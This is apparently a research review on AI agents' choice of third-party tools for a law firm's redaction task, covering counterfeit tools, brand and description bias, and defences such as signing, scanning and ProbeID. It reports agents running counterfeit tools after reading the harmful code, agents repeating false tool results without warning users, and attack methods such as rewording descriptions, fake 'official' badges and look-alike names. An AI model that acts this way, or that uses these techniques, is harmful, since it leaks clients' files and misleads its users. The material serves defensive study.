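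In all 27 original failures, the agent opened the file containing the harmful line and still ran the tool. Perhaps an extra network request looks routine until the agent sees two other tools do the same job without one. In a larger set of matched trials, other instructions helped less.

| Instruction to the agent | Counterfeit runs (of 323) |
|---|---|
| None | 132 |
| Inspect the tool you selected | 82 |
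| Judge whether each external action is necessary | 74 |
| Deliberate before choosing | 54 |
| Compare all the tools | 24 |

Comparison worked less well when the harmful line was further from the file that starts the tool, though it worked better than deliberation at every distance. Across the trials that used the last two instructions, agents ran the counterfeit 21% of the time when the line was in that first file, 25% when it was in a file the first one loaded, and 29% when it was one step further away. Even when the researchers' software forced agents to read every local file a tool could load, one run in 132 used the counterfeit.

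Some models also gained nothing from the instruction. MiniMax M2.5 ran the counterfeit in 17 of 18 trials when told to deliberate and in the same number when told to compare. Its successor, M3, never ran it in 18 trials when told to compare.

The benefit of telling agents to compare is least certain in the most realistic test. Xu and colleagues took nine public packages that read common file formats and planted a network request in one of every three. They tested six recently released models, which together had run the counterfeit in only 2 of 450 trials of the main test. With real packages, the same models ran the altered one in 36 of 162 trials when told to deliberate and 26 of 162 when told to compare. That is a drop of 6.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.6-point rise to a 13-point drop, so comparison may have made no difference.

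One plausible reason is that real packages differ in many harmless ways, so a single extra request is harder to spot than it is among three near-copies. The law firm's two redaction tools would also differ in many ways. Comparison also barely changed the result on two new tasks, editing a configuration file and making thumbnails (26 counterfeit runs of 60 against 25 of 60).

### When the counterfeit is the only tool

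A different test then offered the seven releases with perfect records only one tool per trial. They ran the honest tool in all 175 of its trials and the counterfeit in 55 of 175. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the counterfeit in 3 of 25 trials and Kimi K3 in 14 of 25, although the two had looked equally safe when they had three tools to choose from.

An agent can more easily turn down a suspicious tool when it has alternatives, because it can still finish the job. If the suspicious tool is the only one available, the agent must either run it or leave the job undone. The counts don't show how often the agents missed the harmful code and how often they saw it and ran it anyway.

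The agents left the counterfeit unused in 120 of 175 trials and never turned down an honest tool, so they could often tell the two apart without becoming overcautious. Xu and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the perfect records reflect access to safe alternatives rather than rejection of counterfeits.

This is a reason for the law firm to keep the vetted redactor in the agent's list, even for jobs where another tool would probably fit better, because the agent can compare other tools with it and fall back on it. The risk is greater when the vetted tool can't handle a file at all and a search finds only one tool, from an unknown developer. The firm should tell the agent in advance that it is allowed to report that no suitable tool exists.

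### Why the output can't reveal the leak

Xu and colleagues also prove that nobody can find these failures by grading outputs. Two runs can have the same request, input and correct output, even though one used a genuine tool and the other a counterfeit. A judge who sees only those three things cannot tell whether the tool did something forbidden.

Nothing the judge sees differs between the runs. Whatever its method, even if it involves chance, it must therefore have the same probability r of answering "forbidden" for both. It is right with probability r on the counterfeit run and 1 − r on the honest one. If the two kinds of run are equally common, its accuracy is

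½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½

That is no better than tossing a coin. The argument also applies to a human reviewer, a test suite and an AI model far more capable than the agent, because the output doesn't contain the missing information.

When counterfeits are rare, a judge can have much higher accuracy without being any more useful. If 0.16% of runs use a counterfeit, a judge that labels every run "clean" is right 99.84% of the time but catches none of the counterfeits.

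The proof requires identical outputs, which Xu and colleagues checked only for their own test inputs. A counterfeit that also did its job badly might attract attention, though bad work alone wouldn't reveal a leak. The proof also doesn't cover a judge who sees how the tool ran. Such a judge could tell the two runs apart from a record of network traffic if it showed the forbidden request.

### What coding agents install

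SINGED is an artificial test, but code repositories show what agents choose in ordinary work. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called DepDec-Bench and supports it with a study of 117,062 dependency changes, each of which added, removed or updated a package that a program relies on. The changes came from pull requests (proposed edits to a project's code) in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Agents made 53,277 of the changes and people made the rest.

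The first measure is the share of added or updated dependencies that had a publicly known vulnerability when the author submitted the pull request. It was 2.46% for agents (924 of 37,574) and 1.64% for people (659 of 40,110). The second is the net security effect, the number of changes that fixed a known vulnerability minus the number that introduced one.

| | Fixed | Introduced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
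| Agents | 826 | 924 | −98 |
| People | 1,975 | 659 | +1,316 |

Most of the gap in the second measure comes from people fixing more vulnerabilities, which they may have set out to do. Singla and colleagues don't know whether agents and people did the same kinds of task, and offer the human figures only as context. People averaged almost ten dependency changes per pull request and agents fewer than two, which suggests the tasks differed. The vulnerabilities people introduced were also more often critical (23%, against 12% for agents).

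Still, the agents' mistakes were mostly avoidable, since a patched version already existed for 87% of the vulnerable versions they chose. But for 37% of the agents' vulnerable choices, compared with 13% of people's, the fix required a new major version, which may break existing code. These are flaws in ordinary packages, so the figures show how agents handle public warnings but are weak evidence of how they handle malicious makers.

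Agents may choose old releases partly because they remember version numbers from their training data. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, and examined the runs in which the agent used the expected package. Claude Opus 5.5 chose something other than the latest release in 29% of these runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Both did so in every run that involved GitHub Actions, a system for automating work on code, because it has no standard command for looking up the current version. In npm and PyPI, which have such commands, neither agent chose an old release.

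Some of the old versions were deliberate choices, for instance to keep packages compatible. The latest release also isn't always the safest. An agent that always took the newest version of LiteLLM could have installed one of the malicious versions that attackers published. The law firm's vetted redactor is locked to the version its staff checked, so it will count as out of date as soon as its maker releases another.

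Agents also seldom look at evidence of where software came from. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked assistants to install six research programs in 1,920 trials. Most copies came with some of this evidence, such as a signature, a signed build record, or a list of components. Some had a signature from the wrong party, as might happen after a hijacking. Before deciding whether to install, the assistants opened any of the evidence in only 9 trials, and they never ran a command to verify it. In a smaller test of more capable models, Claude Fable 5 opened none of it in 50 trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol opened none in 72.

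The user had already supplied the program in these trials, so the assistants had some reason to assume it was the right one. An agent choosing between two tools from strangers might inspect them more carefully, as the newer models did with code in SINGED.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) describes agents' choices more favorably, as conservative and security-conscious, because the packages they add are mostly for testing and development. Such packages may never reach the finished product, but they can still run on developers' machines and build servers. The compromised Trivy scanner, for example, did its damage in LiteLLM's build process.

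### Do stronger models question their tools more?

An agent's judgement also matters after it chooses a tool, when it decides whether to believe the result. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that stronger models deferred to the tool more. The tool was a trained model that predicts a research paper's subject from its links to other papers. Agents built on Qwen2.5 models gave the same answer as the tool 60% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion. The tool could also return a score indicating that its prediction might be wrong, but in 83% of cases the largest model made a single call and did not request the score.

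Wang and Vemuri treat this as a serious failure. On papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the agent with the prediction tool was right 71% of the time. Someone who always knew which of three agents to believe (one with this tool, one with a simple lookup of neighbouring papers' subjects, and one with no tool) would have been right 93% of the time. But no real agent has that knowledge, and the agent with the prediction tool couldn't use the lookup, so its only alternative was its own reasoning, which was right 42% of the time.

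Deferring was therefore usually sensible. Agents built on two other model families, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time, which made them less accurate than the tool. These are also small models by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

Newer evidence mostly points the other way. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models altered results from a web search, a document-summarising agent and a program that runs code. Larger models generally repeated the false content less often. GPT-5.4 nano repeated it in 83% of searches and the larger GPT-5.4 mini in 72%. With the code tool, however, the larger of two open GPT models repeated it slightly more often than the smaller one, at 58% against 55%.

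Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. On average, models changed 56% of the answers they had got right on their own after reading altered results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still changed between a third and two-fifths of their correct answers.

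Agents sometimes noticed the problem and carried on. When two Qwen models repeated a false result from the code tool, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 88% of cases. Across the search and code tests, only 4% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user. The SINGED agents also sometimes read the harmful line and ran the tool anyway.

Deference also makes a weaker vetted tool riskier than it first appears. If the law firm's vetted redactor misses a handwritten name, an agent that rarely questions its tools may send the letter out with the name still in it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading results can leave an agent worse off than having no results. The firm should count such errors when it estimates how much better the other redactor is.

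### The missing experiment

None of these studies makes an agent choose between a weaker vetted tool and a better-fitting unvetted one. In SINGED, nobody has vetted any of the three tools, and all three do the job equally well, so an agent gives up no performance by choosing the safe one.

Several other studies come close. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), the tools are all good enough but differ in privilege. The tool-search system from Li and colleagues weighs relevance against risk, but its operator decides how much each counts. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, changed only whether a piece of information came from a trusted source. Agents acted differently in 5.4% of cases where the information competed with other evidence and in 1.7% where it supported that evidence. This isolates the effect of provenance,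 but for statements rather than tools. *Skill-Composer* (2026), a system that assembles skills from several marketplaces, selects them by capability alone and leaves provenance to future work.

The experiment would need tools that differ in quality, and marketplaces already supply them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared five relevant skills for each of 23 tasks, using three combinations of model and agent software. The skills' success rates differed in 27 of the 69 comparisons and were equal in the other 42. In those 42, if one of the five skills had been vetted, an agent could have chosen it without lowering its chance of success.

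Researchers would have to run their own trials to measure how well each tool fits a task, because agents misjudge it. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted tools designed to expose particular mistakes, such as picking a tool that has a suitable name but does the wrong job. According to the AI Accelerator Institute, the most susceptible of the eight models tested fell for these tools about 36 times as often as the least susceptible, and a more expensive model was not always safer than a cheaper one from the same company.

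Each trial could then offer two redactors, one vetted and one unvetted. The researchers would tell the agent which security team checked the vetted one, what the team checked and in which version, and that 0.16% of tools like the unvetted one are malicious. They would gradually raise the extra value of the unvetted tool and record the value at which the agent switches to it. They would do this once for nearly public papers, where a leak costs $500, and once for confidential files, where it costs $50,000. If the vetted tool never leaks and every malicious one does, the switching point shows what kind of rule the agent is following.

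| How the agent treats vetting | Switches for nearly public papers at | Switches for confidential files at |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Any gain | Any gain |
| Gives it a fixed value of $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Compares the gain with the expected loss | $0.80 | $80 |
| Requires it | Never | Never |

An agent that requires vetting would look perfectly safe in a test that counted only leaks. This design includes jobs where the unvetted tool is the better choice, so it would also measure how much the agent's caution hurts its work.

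The researchers should score the agent's choices rather than the leaks that follow, because an agent that chose the unvetted tool 1,000 times would get a malicious one only once or twice on average. They should also rotate the order of the tools, since SINGED showed how much being listed first matters. Finally, they should repeat the test without stating the 0.16% figure or the cost of a leak, which agents seldom know in practice. An agent that switches at the right point only when given those figures can weigh the risk but needs someone to supply the estimates. If it switches at the wrong point even with them, better data about registries won't help it choose.

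## How do labels, descriptions and brand names sway an agent's choice?

The law firm can tell its agent which redactor its security staff have vetted, but the agent also reads the names and descriptions that the tools' makers wrote. Their effect on its choice is easiest to see when the tools are equally good. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten sets of five interchangeable tools, for tasks such as weather forecasting and identifying a text's language. Each set came with 100 requests, and the researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

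They then measured how far the choices were from an even split. If a model picks tool i a share P_i of the time from a set of K tools, its bias is

½ × Σ |P_i − 1/K|

This measure is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if the model always picks the same one of five tools. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated it once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, then averaged the two. A model that always chose the same tool would score 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions, an average of 0.4, because that tool would appear equally often in every position. A model that always took the first tool in the list would also average 0.4.

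| Model | Bias between tools | Bias between positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The other three models fell between these extremes, so most of the seven chose almost as unevenly as an agent following one of those two crude rules. DeepSeek mostly chose by position, much like the SINGED agents that ran the counterfeit when it came first. Most of the models also shared favourites, so a description that sways one model may sway several.

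The best predictor of a model's favourite tool was how closely the tool's description matched the request. Relying on that match is partly sensible, since the description was the main evidence of task fit, but a tool's maker can write the description to match requests. The features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation for any model. Training may explain some of the rest. After Blankenstein and colleagues trained a Qwen model further on text full of references to one tool, that tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, although the tool had not changed.

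In their remedy, a smaller model picks out the tools that can do the job, and software then chooses among them at random. This reduced average bias from 0.38 to 0.09. The smaller model almost never picked an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones.

Random choice is fair to the makers of equally good tools, but the law firm doesn't want to give an unknown redactor the same chance as a vetted one. A random draw also favours whoever lists the most copies. If an attacker lists nine copies of a malicious redactor alongside one honest redactor, the draw picks a malicious copy 90% of the time. The filter wouldn't remove the malicious copies, because a functional counterfeit can do the job.

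### Familiar names

A maker's name can be useful evidence about things the agent can't see. A well-known company has a reputation to lose, which gives it a reason not to steal letters. *Incumbent Advantage*, a June 2026 study of product recommendations, had a language model choose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real and nine were invented, and the model recommended the real one in all 670 valid trials. A careful shopper might do the same, since choosing the known brand meant giving up nothing.

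The harder case is when a familiar name is attached to a worse offer. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 agent models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, using 4,822 requests with specific requirements. A separate model judged which requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list to work out which websites each agent preferred.

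They then looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and counted how often the agent selected only one of the two.

| Website offering the worse result | Website offering the better result | Agent selected the worse result (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These figures alone don't prove that the websites' names were responsible, because results from a preferred site may have been better in ways the requirements didn't cover. So Song and colleagues took pairs of results that met the same requirements, swapped the website names, and left the rest of the text unchanged. Every model chose the same result more often under a preferred name. For products, the difference ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. For hotels and papers, it was smaller,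 at between 2.5 and 24 points.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with news. The study used 3,855 events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked 12 models to choose an article. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices largely followed the names. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when they appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

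In another test, the models sensibly gave a name more weight in its own field. They chose a paper carrying the name of the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. They were less reliable at recognising the same source under different names. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its account name on X. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such confusion by impersonating trusted brands, much as the fake Privacy Filter did.

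Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Song and colleagues got a similar result when they told agents that a website had no bearing on a product's price. But telling a model what to prioritise can work. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest one 70% of the time, up from 48%. The law firm may therefore do better telling its agent to choose from an approved list than to ignore brand names.

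Supplying missing facts also helped. When a preferred shop's listing gave no price, some agents had assumed the shop would be cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced how often agents chose the preferred shop's product by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

Training can create or remove these preferences. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on examples in which one shop supplied the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop 70–75% of the time even when both products were equally good. The models also had an existing preference for Amazon, which they chose 54–63% of the time. Training on balanced examples brought that to within two points of an even split.

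This is a reason for the law firm to give the agent trial results on handwriting, so that the agent doesn't have to guess a tool's quality from its maker's name. The maker's verified identity still helps in judging whether a redactor might keep copies, which trials on sample pages can't show.

Names can sway the choice of tools too. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools, but added a line to one tool's description linking it to a famous company or person. GPT-4.1 used that tool 9–44% more than the other, while Qwen2.5-7B used it at most 6% more. Nobody had verified the connection, and any tool maker could add such a line for free.

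### Statements marked untrusted

Ideally, an agent would ignore a maker's own claims to be trustworthy but respond to a label from someone reliable. Liao and colleagues used 450 tasks to isolate the effect of provenance. Changing a statement's label from trusted to untrusted seldom changed what the agent did, and it mattered most when the statement competed with the right answer.

Most of the changes in those competing cases were improvements, with 4.0% of answers going from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. But competing statements still raised the error rate when they were marked untrusted. The five models made errors 6.7% of the time with no competing statement, 9.5% with an untrusted one and 12.2% with a trusted one. The 12.2% may overstate the errors, because an agent that follows one of two conflicting trusted statements hasn't clearly made a mistake. That reasoning applies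 less to the 9.5%, because the competing statement was marked untrusted.

Untrusted information did more harm when better evidence was missing. In one task, a customer had authorised two bags, but an old record showed a preference for four. Qwen3-4B correctly answered two when it had both pieces of information. It answered four when the researchers removed the authorisation, and two again when they also removed the old record.

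These models had an explicit rule about which sources could determine an answer. Without the rule, errors rose from 9.5% to 14.9% when the prompt included an untrusted competing statement. The benefit varied greatly by model. The rule cut Mistral's errors from 20.8% to 2.7% but didn't help DeepSeek-V2-Lite. All five are open-weight models, some small, so stronger agents may do better. The marks were also plain text in the prompt, which is a problem if a tool's maker can write the same words.

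### Badges that anyone can add

In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) tested agents in a registry where strangers can write tool labels. Their method, LLMCert-T, estimates how often an agent still picks a suitable tool after misleading entries appear.

Each trial starts with a request and 300 ordinary tools. A language model writes five new entries that have names and descriptions but no working code, and software adds markers such as "[official]" or "v2". A search then shortlists ten tools, and the agent chooses one. The language model receives that choice and writes five replacements, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. The trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round.

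After n trials with s successes, Yeon and colleagues calculate the highest true success rate that is still plausible. They find the p that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to s) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j trials out of n. If the true rate were any higher than this p, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so few successes. With 180 successes in 1,000 trials, for example, p is about 0.20.

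The four main models tested were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With the original 300 tools, they chose a suitable one at least 69–75% of the time, at the same level of confidence. When the new entries looked authoritative but did nothing, the upper limit on that rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 50% after one round and 20% after ten. One entry, "TimeBridge Pro [official]", beat a real booking tool in nine of ten rounds.

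The ten-round figure makes the agent look worse at each single choice than it is, because one mistake fails the whole trial. An agent that chose well 85% of the time, independently in each round, would also pass only about 20% of trials. The one-round result is fairer to compare with the result for the original tools, and it is still much worse.

The badges were only part of the cause. When Yeon and colleagues removed them, along with some imitation of real tools' names and inputs, the ten-round limit rose only from 20% to 33%. The descriptions caused much of the harm, and feedback from the agent's earlier choices added to their effect. Guaranteeing that a suitable tool was on the shortlist raised the limit to 43%, so poor search results were also only part of the problem. The best of five defences, a model trained to resist malicious instructions, raised the limit to 30%.

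Such a certificate puts an upper limit on an agent's success rate, so it can show that the agent chooses badly but not that it chooses well. To approve an agent for use, a firm would need a lower limit, measured against the kinds of attack it expects.

### Descriptions written to be chosen

A toolmaker can find out by trial and error which wording gets its tool chosen. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly reword a tool's name and description and keep the version that agents chose most. The tool's average share of selections rose from about 20%, an even split among five tools, to 34% with one model and over 80% with another. Faghih and colleagues found that a few edits to a description could make two models use a tool more than ten times as often as an otherwise identical competitor.

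Praise can outweigh relevant facts. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found that combining several kinds of praise made two OpenAI models about 43 percentage points more likely to choose a tool. This effect was at least as large as that of adding a verifiable specification. Praise also sometimes led models to choose tools whose stated limits were too low for the job.

In BiasBusters, by contrast, promotional words hardly predicted a model's choices. The two results are compatible because the real listings in BiasBusters differed in many ways at once, while Wang added heavy praise to otherwise matching descriptions, which attackers can also do.

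Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 attack cases against ten agents in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* and found that look-alike names and promotional descriptions led agents to harmful tools even when benign ones were available. GPT-5 seemed almost immune in most of these tests, where the attack could succeed only if the agent also obeyed a deceptive message from the tool. But when the promoted tool only had to ask for information it didn't need, 86% of attacks on GPT-5 succeeded, so in the other tests it was probably resisting the deceptive messages and not the promotion.

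A person reading the list may do no better than the agent. In a user study for *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), participants couldn't distinguish attack-generated descriptions from honest ones.

### Why the top result is riskier than the average one

If wording affects which tool looks best, an attacker can partly control how well a tool appears to fit the task. The top-ranked tool may then be much more dangerous than one drawn at random from the same registry.

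Suppose each malicious tool is 20 times as likely as each honest one to come top. With a base rate of 0.16%, the chance that the top result is malicious is

(20 × 0.0016) / (20 × 0.0016 + 0.9984) = 3.1%

For a nearly public document, the law firm's expected loss rises from $0.80 to about $16. That is more than the $7 it gains from the unvetted tool's better fit, so the firm should switch to the vetted redactor. Switching becomes the better choice once malicious tools are about nine times as likely as honest ones to rank first. For confidential files, the vetted redactor was already the better choice.

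The advantage of 20 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true figure. But advantages at different stages can multiply. If an attacker makes a tool four times as likely to reach the shortlist and four times as likely to be chosen from it, the combined advantage is 16, and the chance that the chosen tool is malicious is about 2.5%. The best result in *ToolTweak* was a fourfold gain in being chosen from the shortlist. Inflated download counts, like those suspected in ClawHavoc, might help a tool reach the shortlist.

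The firm is also likely to overestimate the gain, because an agent that picks the most impressive of many descriptions will tend to pick one that exaggerates. If the new redactor is actually worth $90 a job rather than $97, the firm has accepted the extra risk without any gain.

### Honest makers polish their descriptions too

Honest makers also want agents to choose their tools. Sneh and colleagues compare their method to A/B testing, in which companies try several versions of a page and keep the one that performs best. MCP's guidance recommends adding usage examples, and Faghih and colleagues found that these increase a tool's use. Even a false claim need not be malicious, since an agent advertising its services may sincerely overestimate what it can do (*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, 2026).

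This objection is strong because the attacker's advantage depends on what everyone else does. Suppose polishing makes any tool 20 times as likely to come top, and every malicious maker polishes its tools.

| Honest makers who polish equally well | Chance that the top result is malicious | Expected loss, nearly public paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | $15.50 |
| 10% | 1.1% | $5.50 |
| 50% | 0.3% | $1.50 |
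| All | 0.16% | $0.80 |

If more than about 7% of honest makers polish their descriptions as effectively as attackers do, the unvetted redactor is again the better choice for nearly public papers. An agent that treated every well-written description as a warning sign would be too cautious. But attackers may work harder on their descriptions than honest makers do, especially if stolen files are worth more to them than customers' fees.

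The law firm can run its own trials on dummy files to check whether a redactor's description is accurate or inflated. But it can't rule out a malicious maker this way, because a malicious redactor may still read handwriting as well as its maker promises.

The firm can also paraphrase tool descriptions before its agents see them. This reduces the advantage of polished wording, and the firm doesn't need to know which makers are malicious. When Sneh and colleagues tried it, agents spread their choices more evenly among similar tools. If the paraphrase keeps the facts, an honest maker loses only the advantage that came from wording.

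Putting facts such as file limits in separate fields helps too. Wang found that this led agents to choose the capable tool more often, but that sales text beside the fields reduced or erased the benefit. The law firm's software should therefore hide the sales text and show the vetting result in a field the tool's maker can't edit.

That field also needs protection against forgery, such as a signature from the vetting party, which no wording can imitate. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a security design for agents in web browsers, similarly lets a cryptographic check of a tool's origin overrule whatever its maker declares. In its evaluation, the check could not stop an attacker who shared an origin with legitimate tools, because the malicious tool also received a valid credential.

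## Can an agent check or restrict an unvetted tool instead of avoiding it?

Besides using the unvetted redactor freely or avoiding it, the law firm can verify who signed the tool, scan it, try it on dummy files, give it less data, or ask a person. A measure is worth taking if it reduces the likelihood or harm of a leak, or improves the firm's estimate of either, enough to justify the time and money it takes.

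### What a signature covers

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, ties a file to an account. The maker, or the system that builds the maker's software, logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account. Sigstore issues a certificate that names the account and expires within minutes. The maker signs the file's cryptographic fingerprint, and the signature goes into a public log. The software that runs the agent can later check that the file matches the fingerprint, the certificate names the expected account, and the signing happened before the certificate expired.

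Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a standard for recording how a file was built. The build system creates a record of the file's fingerprint, the source code used and the system that built it. The first build level requires only that this record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate each build, so that the maker's own build steps can't forge the record.

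These checks would detect changes made to the redactor after its release, but not letter-copying code written by its maker, because the record would correctly trace that code to the maker's own source. Someone who takes over an honest maker's account may also be able to produce valid signatures. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, compares trusting a signed skill to assuming that a program has no malware because the operating system's vendor signed it.

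Most tools don't have even this evidence. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, counted 74,101 MCP servers. Of these, 5,143 were published as packages on npm or PyPI, and only 2,122 of those packages, about 3% of all the servers, had a signed build record.

A fingerprint check is simpler and catches some rug pulls. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes storing a fingerprint of each tool's source code and refusing access if the code changes, even if the name and version stay the same. For closed-source tools, the scheme can only fingerprint the public description, so it would miss a remote redactor that started keeping copies without changing its description.

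### Scanners that flag almost everything, or almost nothing

A scanner looks for warning signs in a tool's code, descriptions or behaviour. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 different MCP servers, got more than 37,288 running, and studied the results from existing scanners. The scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Schipper's scanner, by contrast, puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

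Scanners for skills also give conflicting results. *After the Party* (2026) compared three of them on 61,990 skills for OpenClaw, and they disagreed on whether to flag 38% of the skills. Judged against reference verdicts, each scanner found between 22% and 61% of the skills that should have been flagged, and between 51% and 75% of its flags were correct.

Combining scanners doesn't solve the problem, partly because they check for different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), at least one of three scanners flagged more than half of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.7%. A marketplace would lose most of its listings if it rejected every flagged skill, and would reject almost nothing if it rejected only those that all three scanners flagged.

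The clearest evidence of what scanners miss comes from *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), in which Zhao, Liu and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, flagged four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It mostly ignored everything in a server except those descriptions. It also had to start a server to scan it, so any malicious start-up code ran before the scan finished. A second scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, used a language model to read the code. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code and seven of the ten with malicious code inside a tool, but only two of the ten with harmful outputs. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. The 120 servers share a small pool of malicious parts, so these catch rates may not carry over to other attacks.

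Watching a tool run can reveal more than reading its code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Code analysis caught two and missed all seven written in JavaScript. Running the servers in an isolated environment caught all nine.

A false alarm would lead the law firm to reject a safe redactor, and a miss would lead it to use a malicious one. The table below assumes that 0.16% of tools are malicious and that the firm uses the vetted redactor whenever the scanner flags the new one.

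| Scanner | Expected loss on a confidential file after a clean result | Average gain per nearly public paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $6.20 |
| Flags 3.3% of malicious tools and no honest ones | $77 | $6.23 |
| Flags every malicious tool and 96.9% of honest ones | $0 | $0.22 |
| Flags 90% of malicious tools and 10% of honest ones | $8.90 | $6.21 |

The second scanner misses as much as mcp-scan did. Its clean result is almost worthless, and a firm that treated it as vetting would accept a $77 expected loss to gain $7. The third scanner rejects most safe tools. The few tools that pass are safe, but the firm gives up nearly all the benefit of the better redactor.

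For a nearly public paper, a flag should change the firm's choice only if malicious tools are about nine times as likely as honest ones to set it off. A scanner that flags 96.89% of servers falls far short of that. Even if it flags every malicious server, malicious servers are only 1.03 times as likely as honest ones to be flagged.

The firm also needs to know whether a scan took place. Schipper points out that dashboards often show the same green whether a scan found nothing or was never run. In the September count, 1,944 servers would have received one of the two best grades even though the scanner had never analysed their source code.

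### Checking that a tool is still the same tool

If the vetted redactor runs on its maker's server, the firm has no file to fingerprint, but it could still check whether the tool gives the same answers as before. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this.

When the firm approves the tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test inputs and records the responses. Later, before the agent uses a tool, ProbeID secretly picks some of those inputs and sends them to every candidate. It removes details that naturally vary, such as timestamps, and scores each response from 0 to 1 by how much it differs from the recorded one. It chooses the candidate with the lowest average difference.

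Its guarantee depends on how different the impostors are. Let γ be the gap between the real tool's average difference from the record and that of the closest impostor. If there are N candidates, one of them is the real tool, and the tests are random and independent, ProbeID chooses correctly with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of tests m satisfies

m > (2 / γ²) × ln(2N / δ)

With ten candidates, a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, that takes 48 tests per candidate. With a hundred candidates, it takes 67 each. But if the gap shrinks to 0.1, ten candidates require 1,199 tests each, so detecting a subtle change takes far more tests than detecting many obvious fakes.

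ProbeID abstains if even the best candidate differs too much from the record, or if the two best are too close to tell apart. With suitable thresholds, the chance that it makes a choice and gets it wrong is at most δ. This bound covers all cases, including abstentions, so the error rate among the choices it makes can be higher than δ. For example, if δ is 5% and ProbeID abstains nine times out of ten, half of its choices could be wrong.

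ProbeID picked the right tool in 95.6% of 450 cases when it had to choose, though each case included eight impostors that had copied the real tool's description. Methods that relied on descriptions did about as well as chance (one in nine). Under its strict rule for abstaining, ProbeID chose a tool in only 15.3% of cases, but all of those choices were correct.

The researchers also tested an agent on 16 tasks after replacing some tools with altered versions. Wrong values from those tools reached the agent in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the change. The benchmark scored every task as a success with or without ProbeID, so ordinary performance measures would not have revealed the problem.

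A tool's behaviour can change even when its version is locked. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools gave different responses under the same version number, three of them after a reinstallation brought in a different version of another package. None of the seven changes was evidence of malice, but a strict check would block such tools until someone recorded their new responses.

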